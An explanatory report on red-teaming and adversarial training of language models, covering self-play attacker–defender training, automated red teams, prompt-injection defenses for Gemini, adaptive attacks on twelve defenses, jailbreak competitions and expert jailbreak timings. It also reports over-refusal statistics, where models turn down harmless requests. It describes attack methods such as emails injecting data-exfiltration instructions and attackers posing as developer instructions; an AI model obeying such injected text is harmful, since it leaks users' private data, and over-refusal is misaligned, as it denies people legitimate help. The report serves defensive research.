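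In AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. With the restaurant-review chatbot, for example, the attacker rewords a request for a fake review so that the chatbot will comply, or rewords a request for help with an honest review so that the chatbot will refuse. The attacker gets no reward for gibberish in either case. The second kind of attack also produces harmless requests that look harmful, which developers otherwise have to write separately.

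The attacker writes two versions of each request. A judge model checks that both keep the original meaning, since turning a request for an honest review into a request for a fake one would be cheating. The defender then answers each version twice. The judge picks the better answer to each version, and training makes the defender more likely to give answers like it. The judge then compares the two winning answers to see which version worked better for the attacker, and training favors that version. An attack therefore has to do well even against the better of the defender's two answers.

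Paulus and colleagues compare answers in pairs because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving one answer a reliable score. In the underlying mathematical model, each answer y has a hidden reward R(y), and the judge prefers y to another answer z with probability σ(R(y) − R(z)). The function σ converts the difference in rewards into a probability, which is 50% when the rewards are equal and nearly 100% when y's reward is much higher.

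Each player is then trained to maximise the average value of R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). π(y) is the probability the model now gives to a text y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. For the attacker, y is the reworded request. Without the penalty, the attacker could drift into unreadable strings of characters. Paulus and colleagues show that an idealised version of the game has exactly one equilibrium, a point at which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. Their proof assumes that each player can choose any probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that training two real networks will reach that point.

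The penalty also means AdvGame trains against attacks in ordinary language. Paulus and colleagues suggest leaving unreadable strings to a filter that detects improbable text. They used the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and report that the defenders resisted adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models did. The Qwen2.5 defender lost no general ability. The trained attacker also worked against models it hadn't trained with.

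OpenAI's design matches AdvGame's on the main points. Its attackers and defenders are separate models, and their rewards aren't usually exact opposites. In the email example, a defender that wrote gibberish would lose its reward for listing the meetings, but the attacker would earn nothing because the contacts would still be safe.

### Automating the repair as well

In self-play, the attacks change but the training method usually stays the same. ReSI, a system by Zheng and colleagues, also automates the choice of training method by trying out combinations of attack and training methods. One of its three sources of attacks is MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender together. Zheng and colleagues also trained models with MAGIC alone, so their results compare a search over several methods with one fixed form of adversarial training.

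They tested the models with X-Teaming, in which several cooperating agents plan a jailbreak and adapt it over a conversation. None of the training attacks came from X-Teaming. The table shows how often it succeeded:

| Model | Before | After A3 | After MAGIC | After ReSI | Updates accepted by ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% | 64.2% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 2 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100% | 95.6% | 78.6% | 27.7% | 2 |
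| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% | 57.2% | 97.5% | 37.7% | 3 |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% | 58.5% | not tested | 43.4% | 1 |

MAGIC did as well as ReSI on Qwen but hardly changed DeepSeek. A developer who had tried it only on Qwen would have been badly misled about how well it works. This supports testing several repairs on each model, but it doesn't prove that the search itself made the difference, because ReSI could also draw on more sources of attacks than MAGIC alone.

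ReSI and MAGIC tied against X-Teaming on Qwen, but ReSI did less harm to ordinary use. Qwen fully answered 98.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest after ReSI, compared with 92.0% after MAGIC. H-CoT, an attack that interferes with a model's written reasoning, was also absent from ReSI's training pool. ReSI cut the attack's success rate from 72–100% to 0–18%.

Zheng and colleagues call the process recursive, but they note that only the model changes from round to round, while the search procedure and the tests for accepting an update stay the same. For every model, the process stopped after one to three accepted updates because no candidate in the next round passed the tests.

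Those tests don't cover reasoning or knowledge, which may explain how an update that weakened Ministral passed them. Ministral's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 71.2% to 66.2%. The other three models kept or improved their scores.

Zheng and colleagues also ran X-Teaming on leading commercial and open models. Its success rate ranged from 56.7% against GPT-5.6-Luna to 84.9% against Claude Opus 5. OpenAI reported the 0.05% failure rate for a different version in the GPT-5.6 family, but Luna's result fits with OpenAI's acknowledgment that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. A model's resistance to prompt injections seems to be a poor guide to how it will handle a user who gradually steers it toward harmful help.

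### ReSI in a finished model

Shanghai AI Laboratory used ReSI to train Safin-1.5, the model whose developers keep hazardous knowledge in removable components. They began with Safin-1, added the components, and then applied ReSI. Results for all three stages appear in *Safin-1.5*, though not in one place:

| | Safin-1 | With removable components | Safin-1.5, after ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-CoT attacks that succeeded | 82.0% | 64.0% | 14.0% |
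| X-Teaming attacks that succeeded | 64.8% | not given | 32.1% |
| Harmless XSTest requests fully answered | 88.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 85.6% | 92.6% | 87.1% |

The developers mostly compare Safin-1.5 with Safin-1, which makes the drop in its willingness to answer harmless requests look small, at 1.6 percentage points. The drop is 8.4 points when Safin-1.5 is compared with the model that ReSI started from. The leading models in the same comparison answered between 98.8% and 100% of these requests, so Safin-1.5 is unusually cautious.

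The 14.0% for H-CoT may be a little too low, because the developers used some H-CoT prompts to choose between training recipes and versions of the model, although they left the attack out of training. The older A3 method reached the same 14.0% from the same starting model but did much more damage to instruction following, which fell to 72.5%. The developers did not use X-Teaming to make these choices, and its success rate fell by half, so it gives better evidence that the training carried over to new attacks.

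An earlier experiment shows why the developers ran ReSI on the full model and deleted the hazardous components only afterwards. When they gave the public version of the model further ordinary training, its score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge rose from 36.2% to 64.0%, where guessing would score 25%. When they gave the full model the same training and then deleted the components, it scored only 40.8%. After ReSI, the model scored 43.7%, compared with 82.6% for Safin-1.

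### Anthropic's Anvil

Anthropic's automated red team, Anvil, takes a different approach from GPT-Red. It runs many independent copies of Claude with tools for testing a target, and it relies mainly on Claude's general reasoning and skill as an agent. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Anvil had beaten human participants in its bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that Anvil found a more serious weakness than the best human submission in 23 of 24 settings and tied in the other. The settings combined eight challenges about biological weapons with three generations of safeguards. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

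The safeguards in this comparison were classifiers, separate models that screen what users send and what Claude answers. The result therefore doesn't show how well Claude's own post-training would resist the attacks, and the natural fix is to retrain the classifiers. The 24 settings also overlap heavily, because the same eight challenges appear three times. Anvil's lead is still convincing, but it rests on fewer than 24 separate problems.

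Anthropic published a technical post with more detail in November. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news account of the post, people in one of the biology bounties spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe weakness in one of the eight challenges and milder ones in three others.

People did try more kinds of attack than Anvil. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of attacks from both into 54 strategies. Both used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. The strategies that only people used were less effective, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for Anvil's own. Even so, a developer who replaced the bounties with Anvil would have missed a third of the strategies in these samples, and a weak strategy may become effective after the next change to the classifiers.

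Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside experts on cybersecurity tasks. The experts reported getting past the safeguards in 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried. Anthropic counted only two of these, because it didn't allow the experts to use a less protected model to write or run any of the code. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations under that rule, within three and a half hours each. The rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could use a second model, so the experts' 11 reported successes may be a better measure of the actual danger than the two Anthropic counted.

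Anvil is generally a stronger attacker when it runs on a stronger version of Claude. It also needs a version without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic turned them on for the attacking model, they blocked up to 97% of the sessions, usually at the first request. An outsider would therefore struggle to build the same system on the public version of Claude, though Claude's safeguards wouldn't stop someone with a capable open model.

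Anthropic has also used Anvil to improve its defenses. One group of classifiers is meant to stop users from extracting the hidden reasoning that Claude produces before it answers. Anthropic tested successive versions by replaying a fixed set of attacks, letting Anvil adapt its attacks to each version, and measuring how often attempts succeeded in real traffic.

The classifiers' miss rate on the fixed attacks fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In real traffic, the success rate of attacks fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole drop to Anvil because it had made other improvements at the same time.

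The improvement looked much smaller when Anvil could adapt. 智东西 reports the number of requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions had extracted a substantial amount of reasoning. This rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1. The newer classifiers stopped nearly all of the old attacks, but an attacker who could change methods needed only about three times as many requests as before.

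## Do the gains hold against attackers the model has not met?

Retrained language models show the kind of gap that Anvil exposed in Anthropic's classifiers. The same retraining can appear to fix a weakness almost completely or hardly at all, depending on how much freedom the attacker has in the test.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a developer has retrained the chatbot that wrote fake reviews and wants to know how well the repair works. It could run any of these tests:

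| Test | What the tester does | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts | Replays the requests that worked before | The repair fixed the known cases |
| New prompts of a known kind | Writes fresh requests with the tricks that appeared in training | The model didn't just memorize those cases |
| A withheld kind | Uses a trick the developer kept out of training | Some of the lesson carries over to other tricks |
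| A new attacker with a fixed budget | Gives an outsider, say, 200 tries with any method | Someone with fresh ideas can't break the model quickly |
| An adaptive attacker who knows the defense | Explains the repair to the attacker, who can then keep revising the attack | The repair doesn't depend on attackers being ignorant or giving up early |

Developers tend to report their largest gains on the weaker tests, as with Microsoft's 75% reduction for Phi-3. Gains are usually smaller on attacks withheld from training, as with AutoRed and GPT-5.6.

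It is reasonable to tell the attacker how the defense works. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know this, because designs leak and attackers can often work them out by experiment. If a defense works only while it is secret, its developer can't know how long it will keep working.

### Gemini 2.5 against old and new attacks

Google DeepMind ran several of these tests on one model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. In a typical scenario, a user mentions a passport number and later asks Gemini to summarize an email. The email contains an instruction to send the number to the attacker. The attacker knows neither the number nor the conversation, so the same email has to work across many conversations.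 The attack success rate is the share of test conversations in which the best email makes Gemini send the number.

Three algorithms wrote the attacks. TAP drafts many versions, keeps the promising ones and writes new versions based on them. Actor-Critic has one model write and another suggest improvements, guided by how likely the target is to comply. Beam Search adds random strings of characters and keeps those that make compliance more likely. At least one of the three succeeded in over 70% of conversations in every setting against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defenses. Finding a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

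To build training data, the team created thousands more attacks based on these. To get good answers, it gave Gemini an extra warning about private information and kept the answers that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. It trained Gemini 2.5 on the results with SFT and also used RL. The training data included attacks that exploited email functions, but none that exploited calendar functions.

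The team first replayed 1,799 attacks that it had developed against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were absent from the training data. Their success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Then it ran the three algorithms against Gemini 2.5 itself:

| Attack method | Email (in training), Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar (withheld), Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
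|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarize these results as a reduction of about 47%, which is the average fall in percentage points across the six comparisons. But a real attacker would choose the best method, and for the calendar that method still worked 94.6% of the time. They acknowledge that if they had stopped after replaying the old attacks, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

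The email figures match those for 2.5 Flash in Google's main report on the Gemini 2.5 family, so the main report's figures appear to come from a tool included in the model's training. A reader who saw only that report would get too favorable an impression.

Even the calendar test could have been harder, because although the tool was new to the model, the same three algorithms had produced the training attacks. The 0% for Beam Search may also be too low, since the defense may have disrupted the feedback that the algorithm relied on. That probably happened when the team tested other defenses, where some attacks developed against the undefended model worked better than attacks developed against the defended one.

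In the calendar scenario, placing a warning about private information after the untrusted text worked better than training. The warning cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, and to 6.2% on the retrained Gemini 2.5. One drawback is that a user may want Gemini to share private information, such as when sending a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning is too closely suited to their simple scenarios, in which the attacker needs only one extra action from the model.

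### Twelve defenses against stronger attackers

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a much broader test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues). They attacked 12 defenses, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

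The researchers used four families of attacker. All of them propose an attack, score the result, select the most promising attempts and use these to improve the next proposal:

- Gradient-based attackers use the model's internal calculations to decide which words to change. The researchers found these unreliable for text and used one against only a single defense.
- Their RL attacker is a language model that writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds. Training then updates the attacker's weights. It also received the methodology section of the paper that described each defense.
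- Their search attacker keeps a pool of attacks, has Gemini 2.5 Pro write variations on some of them, and retains the best. It could send up to 800 queries per task.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions as it responded, but the organisers didn't tell them which defense they faced, or whether there was one.

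Three of the 12 defenses had trained a model on attack data. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed against the RL attacker on 100% of the harmful requests tested. StruQ trains a model to keep the user's instructions separate from the data it is processing. The RL attacker made the model print a fixed phrase instead of the right answer in every case tested, mostly by presenting its own text as instructions from the system's developer, the confusion StruQ was meant to prevent.

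The third, Meta SecAlign, had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. The search attacker reached 96%. Because Meta SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers' results for both models give a fairly clean measure of what the training achieved:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack succeeded | 35% | 5% |
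| Search attack succeeded | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to the first success | 14 | 37 |

The training prevented most of the fixed attacks and hardly any of the adaptive ones, although the attacker had to work about two and a half times as hard. (The 5% differs from the 2% reported earlier because Nasr and colleagues ran their own test on a subset of AgentDojo.)

The other nine defenses didn't retrain the main model. Two of them added instructions or markers to the prompt. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but attacks found by search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Attacks found by search also got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

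Results for MELON, one of the remaining defenses, give some idea of how much it helps an attacker to know a defense's design. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since this suggests that the instructions came from the data. The search attacker beat it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without knowing how it worked, so most of the attacker's success in this case came from persistence. The rate rose to 95% when the researchers explained the method to the attacker.

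People and the search attacker both tried the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% and people collectively in 100%. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario independently while the search ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Automated attackers have also improved since then. GPT-Red and Anvil both outperformed human contestants in 2026, so developers can no longer safely assume that people are the strongest attackers. But one automated attacker's failure still doesn't prove that all others would fail, whether human or automated.

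### Would training against a moving attacker work better?

Nasr and colleagues think the three trained defenses failed because their training used attacks that were fixed in advance or too weak. They compare this with research on image classifiers, where attackers make small changes to a picture so that the model mislabels it.

Let L(θ, a) measure how badly a model with weights θ handles an attack a. Training on fixed data adjusts θ to minimise the average of L(θ, a) over a list of attacks. Robust optimisation instead minimises the largest value of L(θ, a) over all attacks in a permitted set. The worst attack changes as the model learns, so training has to keep searching for it.

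Nasr and colleagues write that only robust optimisation has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack that the training covered. Self-play applies the idea behind robust optimisation to language models.

This explanation is plausible, but they didn't train a language model this way to test it. The comparison with images is also imperfect. An attacker on an image classifier might be allowed to change each pixel only slightly, and simple algorithms are good at finding damaging examples within that limit. An attacker on a language model could use almost anything a person might write, and no known algorithm reliably finds the worst case. The benefit of training against a moving attacker is therefore limited by how well that attacker finds damaging inputs.

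The better evidence comes from OpenAI's small controlled experiment, in which the self-play attacker produced the most robust defender. Most of Google's attacks on Gemini came from algorithms that had targeted earlier versions of the model, so Gemini's failure on the calendar test also fits the argument. Neither result shows how well a model trained through self-play would resist an attacker who had full knowledge of its training and was as persistent as those in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

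Another reason not to read too much into the failure of the 12 defenses is that the three that used training were research projects built on open models, and companies usually have more data and computing power for such training. However, the researchers also ran their search attacker on two commercial models without added defenses. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on every task. GPT-5 Mini, which had resisted all the fixed attacks, failed on 75% of them, and the researchers expect that a larger budget would have raised this figure.

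The researchers assumed that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort this would take. This assumption is a fair reason to question the RL results, since the attacker needed its own training and learned from the target's word probabilities, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot often can't see. It is a weaker reason to question the search results, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and an attacker can easily run that many.

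The scores also can't be used to rank the defenses. The researchers followed each defense's original evaluation where they could, so success meant printing a phrase in one test and giving harmful instructions in another. The contest figures are even harder to compare. For example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with no defense, and 23.8% succeeded on the same task when the agent had a filter. The filter probably didn't make the agent easier to attack. Different people may have tried the two challenges, or the same people may have reused what they had learned.

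### Thousands of people against commercial models

Two larger competitions, both held on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI, tested models that companies were selling or about to release. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated workplaces, such as a clinic's records system. About 62,000 attempts (roughly 3%) succeeded, and every model eventually broke every type of rule tested.

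The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. These attacks were the best from a large crowd, so ten tries with them are far more likely to succeed than ten tries by a newcomer. But anyone who downloads a collection of tested attacks has the same advantage.

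*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second competition, which had stricter criteria for success. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of this in the agent's final message to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

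Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, even though Google had trained the Gemini 2.5 models against prompt injections. Attackers broke it in all 37 scored scenarios. It was weakest when operating a computer through screenshots, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% when it called tools directly. Shi and colleagues had worked mostly with text, so this could be another case of training that didn't carry over to an unfamiliar setting.

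Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, or about 60 of 12,000. The successes were all in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and no attempt succeeded in the other 24. The overall average doesn't show this difference, which matters a lot to a company whose product resembles one of the 13.

Dziemian and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A strong model's excellent score against attacks found on weak models is therefore little evidence that it can resist other attacks.

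In the same replay, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is probably more robust, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the set included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

The competition's rates aren't estimates of how often attacks succeed in real products. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. The organisers also switched off separate filters and disabled step-by-step reasoning on most models. But each attack had only one turn to work, whereas a real attacker might be able to try again after seeing the agent's response.

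### How long does an expert need?

A tester can measure how long it takes to find a successful attack instead of counting successes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests related to biological weapons, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known method. Breaking the later one took a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

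This is one of the clearest signs that models have become harder to break, and the testers were outsiders who could adapt their attacks. But post-training can explain only part of the improvement, because companies had also added monitors that check conversations as they happen and had become faster at fixing reported jailbreaks. The comparison also involves only two systems. AISI found that basic jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems, and it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

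The protection can also be narrow. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment rather than to greater model capability.

Results from 2026 don't show a continuing rise. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over several turns, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

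AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's description of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated these attacks, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. GPT-5.6's strong resistance to GPT-Red's prompt injections evidently didn't extend to jailbreaks.

The seven hours in 2025 were for biology and the six hours in 2026 were for cyberattacks, which companies had previously put less effort into preventing, so the two figures do not show that progress has stopped. Six hours may be a real improvement against cyberattacks. A single test's result also depends on luck and on what the experts have learned from earlier models.

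Expert hours may become a less useful measure of how difficult an attack is. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does most of the searching, the difficulty depends more on computing power and on how many queries a company allows before it closes the attacker's account.

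### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

Developers can accept nearly all of these results and still defend their repairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a defense only has to make an attack more trouble than it is worth. By that standard, a repair can be useful even if a skilled attacker can defeat it.

How much a lower attack success rate helps depends on how many times the attacker can try. If each independent attempt succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If retraining cuts the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. At one cent per attempt, the attacker would spend $10 instead of $1 for the same chance of success.

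Suppose a success is worth V to the attacker, an attempt costs c, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Another attempt is worth making whenever p × V is greater than c. If a success is worth $100 and an attempt costs one cent, retraining has to push p below 0.01% to deter the attacker. If each attempt also carries a one-in-four chance of losing an account worth $20, the expected cost of an attempt rises to about $5, and retraining only has to push p below about 5%. Because retraining lowers p while monitoring and account bans raise c, a modest repair combined with good monitoring can deter an attacker whom neither would deter alone.

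Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either attackers or defenders. Some targets may be practically impossible to break, however many times attackers try, and this might be true of some of the 24 scenarios in which nobody beat Claude Opus 4.5. But attackers also learn from their failures. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. That trend pools many people and scenarios, so it doesn't show that any single target would eventually be broken.

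The measured increases in attackers' effort are mostly small. Meta SecAlign's training raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, and Morasso and colleagues' repair of Llama 3.1 made their search three to four times as long. Gemini 2.5's training brought no increase in the calendar scenario, where TAP found its best attack on Gemini 2.5 after 2,160 queries, compared with 4,320 on Gemini 2.0. When the original attack costs less than $10, tripling the price is unlikely to discourage anyone with a reason to carry it out. AISI measured a much larger increase, 40-fold, but it came from several layers of protection in a heavily defended area.

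Making a model harder to jailbreak works best against people with little skill or little to gain. Someone who wants a fake restaurant review will probably give up after a few refusals and write it by hand. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the seven hours its experts took to develop a similar jailbreak. The added difficulty also matters more when attackers can't practice unnoticed, because a company that sees hundreds of suspicious requests from one account can close the account.

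Even a repair that deters nobody can reduce the harm when an attacker gets one try at each of many targets. Suppose a criminal emails a prompt injection to a million people, and each recipient's assistant reads it once. If the repair cuts the attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the number of victims falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The criminal will send the emails either way, because sending them costs almost nothing. The repair would do much less for a single executive whose assistant the criminal can attack every day for a year.

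The argument based on attackers' effort is weakest when they can reuse a successful attack. In the second competition, 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, that is about 25 seconds of work per person, and none of them needs the expert's skill. The developer then has to find and block the jailbreak before it spreads. An attacker can also develop a prompt injection privately, on their own account with the same assistant, so the victim's assistant receives only the finished version.

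A safeguard that takes an expert a few hours to break won't stop a well-funded group that wants help with a weapon. If anyone can download the model, an attacker may not even need a jailbreak. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't patch copies that other people already have.

A delay can still be useful if defenders use the time. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. For example, if the best models can find flaws in widely used software, strong safeguards give the software's maintainers time to find and fix those flaws first. The buffer lasts only until a poorly protected model can do the same work. In 2026, AISI found that two leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four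 to seven months earlier, so maintainers may have less than a year.

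## What do the repairs cost, and do they last?

A repair that makes a chatbot harder to attack can also make it less useful to people who mean no harm. The usual side effect is over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a chatbot trained not to write fake restaurant reviews might also refuse to correct the spelling in a real customer's review.

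### Measuring over-refusal with pairs

A developer can't detect over-refusal with harmful prompts alone, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 harmful questions that differ from them as little as possible. For example, one harmless question is about killing a Python process (stopping a running program), and its harmful counterpart is about killing a person.

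The harmless questions come in ten types, including figures of speech, definitions, historical events and violence in video games. Meta's first release of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on questions that named a safe setting, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and fully refused 24 of those 25. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which the model is too sensitive to particular words.

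Training caused only some of Llama 2's refusals. The model came with a system prompt, instructions it receives before every conversation, and without that prompt the rate of full refusals fell to 14%. Meta later stopped recommending the prompt. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions, and most of those it refused asked for private details about fictional characters.

### A trade-off that developers can improve

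Microsoft ran XSTest on its Phi-3 models and several competitors. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* gives these refusal rates:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |

There is a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Mistral refused almost none of either, and the two models that refused the most harmful prompts also refused more than a fifth of the harmless ones. But the size of the trade-off varies a lot between models. Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and about a fifth as many harmless ones (6 of the 250, compared with 31). Microsoft's report says that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which understates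 the difference. Phi-3-medium also did better than Phi-3-mini on both measures, although Microsoft trained them on nearly the same safety data.

These figures don't show what would happen if Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse 96% of the harmful prompts. Repairing the last few failures may have the worst side effects, as Liang and colleagues expected for the failures left after their ARES repair.

Whether a stricter model is worth using depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous, and that its models behave as they did on XSTest. Replacing Phi-3-medium with Phi-3-small would lead the service to refuse 175 more harmful requests and 1,400 more harmless ones, or eight harmless requests for each harmful one. That would be a bad tradeoff if the harmful requests were for fake restaurant reviews, and probably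 a good one if they were for help with a biological weapon.

An earlier experiment shows that relatively few safety examples can make a model overcautious. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the mix, made the model's answers much less harmful. With 2,000, it gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest.

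Standard benchmarks showed no sign of this. On BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. A developer who checked only for lost ability would have concluded that the extra safety data did no harm.

Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The WildTeaming experiments support this explanation, because including such prompts prevented most over-refusal on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

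### Partial answers instead of refusals

For some requests, neither full compliance nor refusal is a good response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned to either comply or refuse, answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the more suspicious one. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

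OpenAI's alternative, called safe completion, trains the model on whether its answer is safe. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose among answering fully, giving general guidance without the dangerous details, and declining with an explanation and an alternative. In the RL stage, one grader scores the answer's safety (s) and another scores its helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s.

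Suppose someone asks how burglars get past a common type of lock. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, earning a reward of 0. A one-line refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, earning 0.1. An overview of the lock's weaknesses, with advice on choosing a better lock, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, earning 0.6. Unlike the reward in ReSI, this one discourages curt refusals.

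But the formula can favor a less safe answer. If a more detailed answer scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, it would score 0.72 overall, more than the completely safe overview. The method therefore relies on the safety grader marking dangerous details down heavily.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes and about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Across all malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness than the other version's, on a four-point scale.

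Part of that last gain follows from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score. The human ratings are better evidence, because the raters applied their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer 30% of the time.

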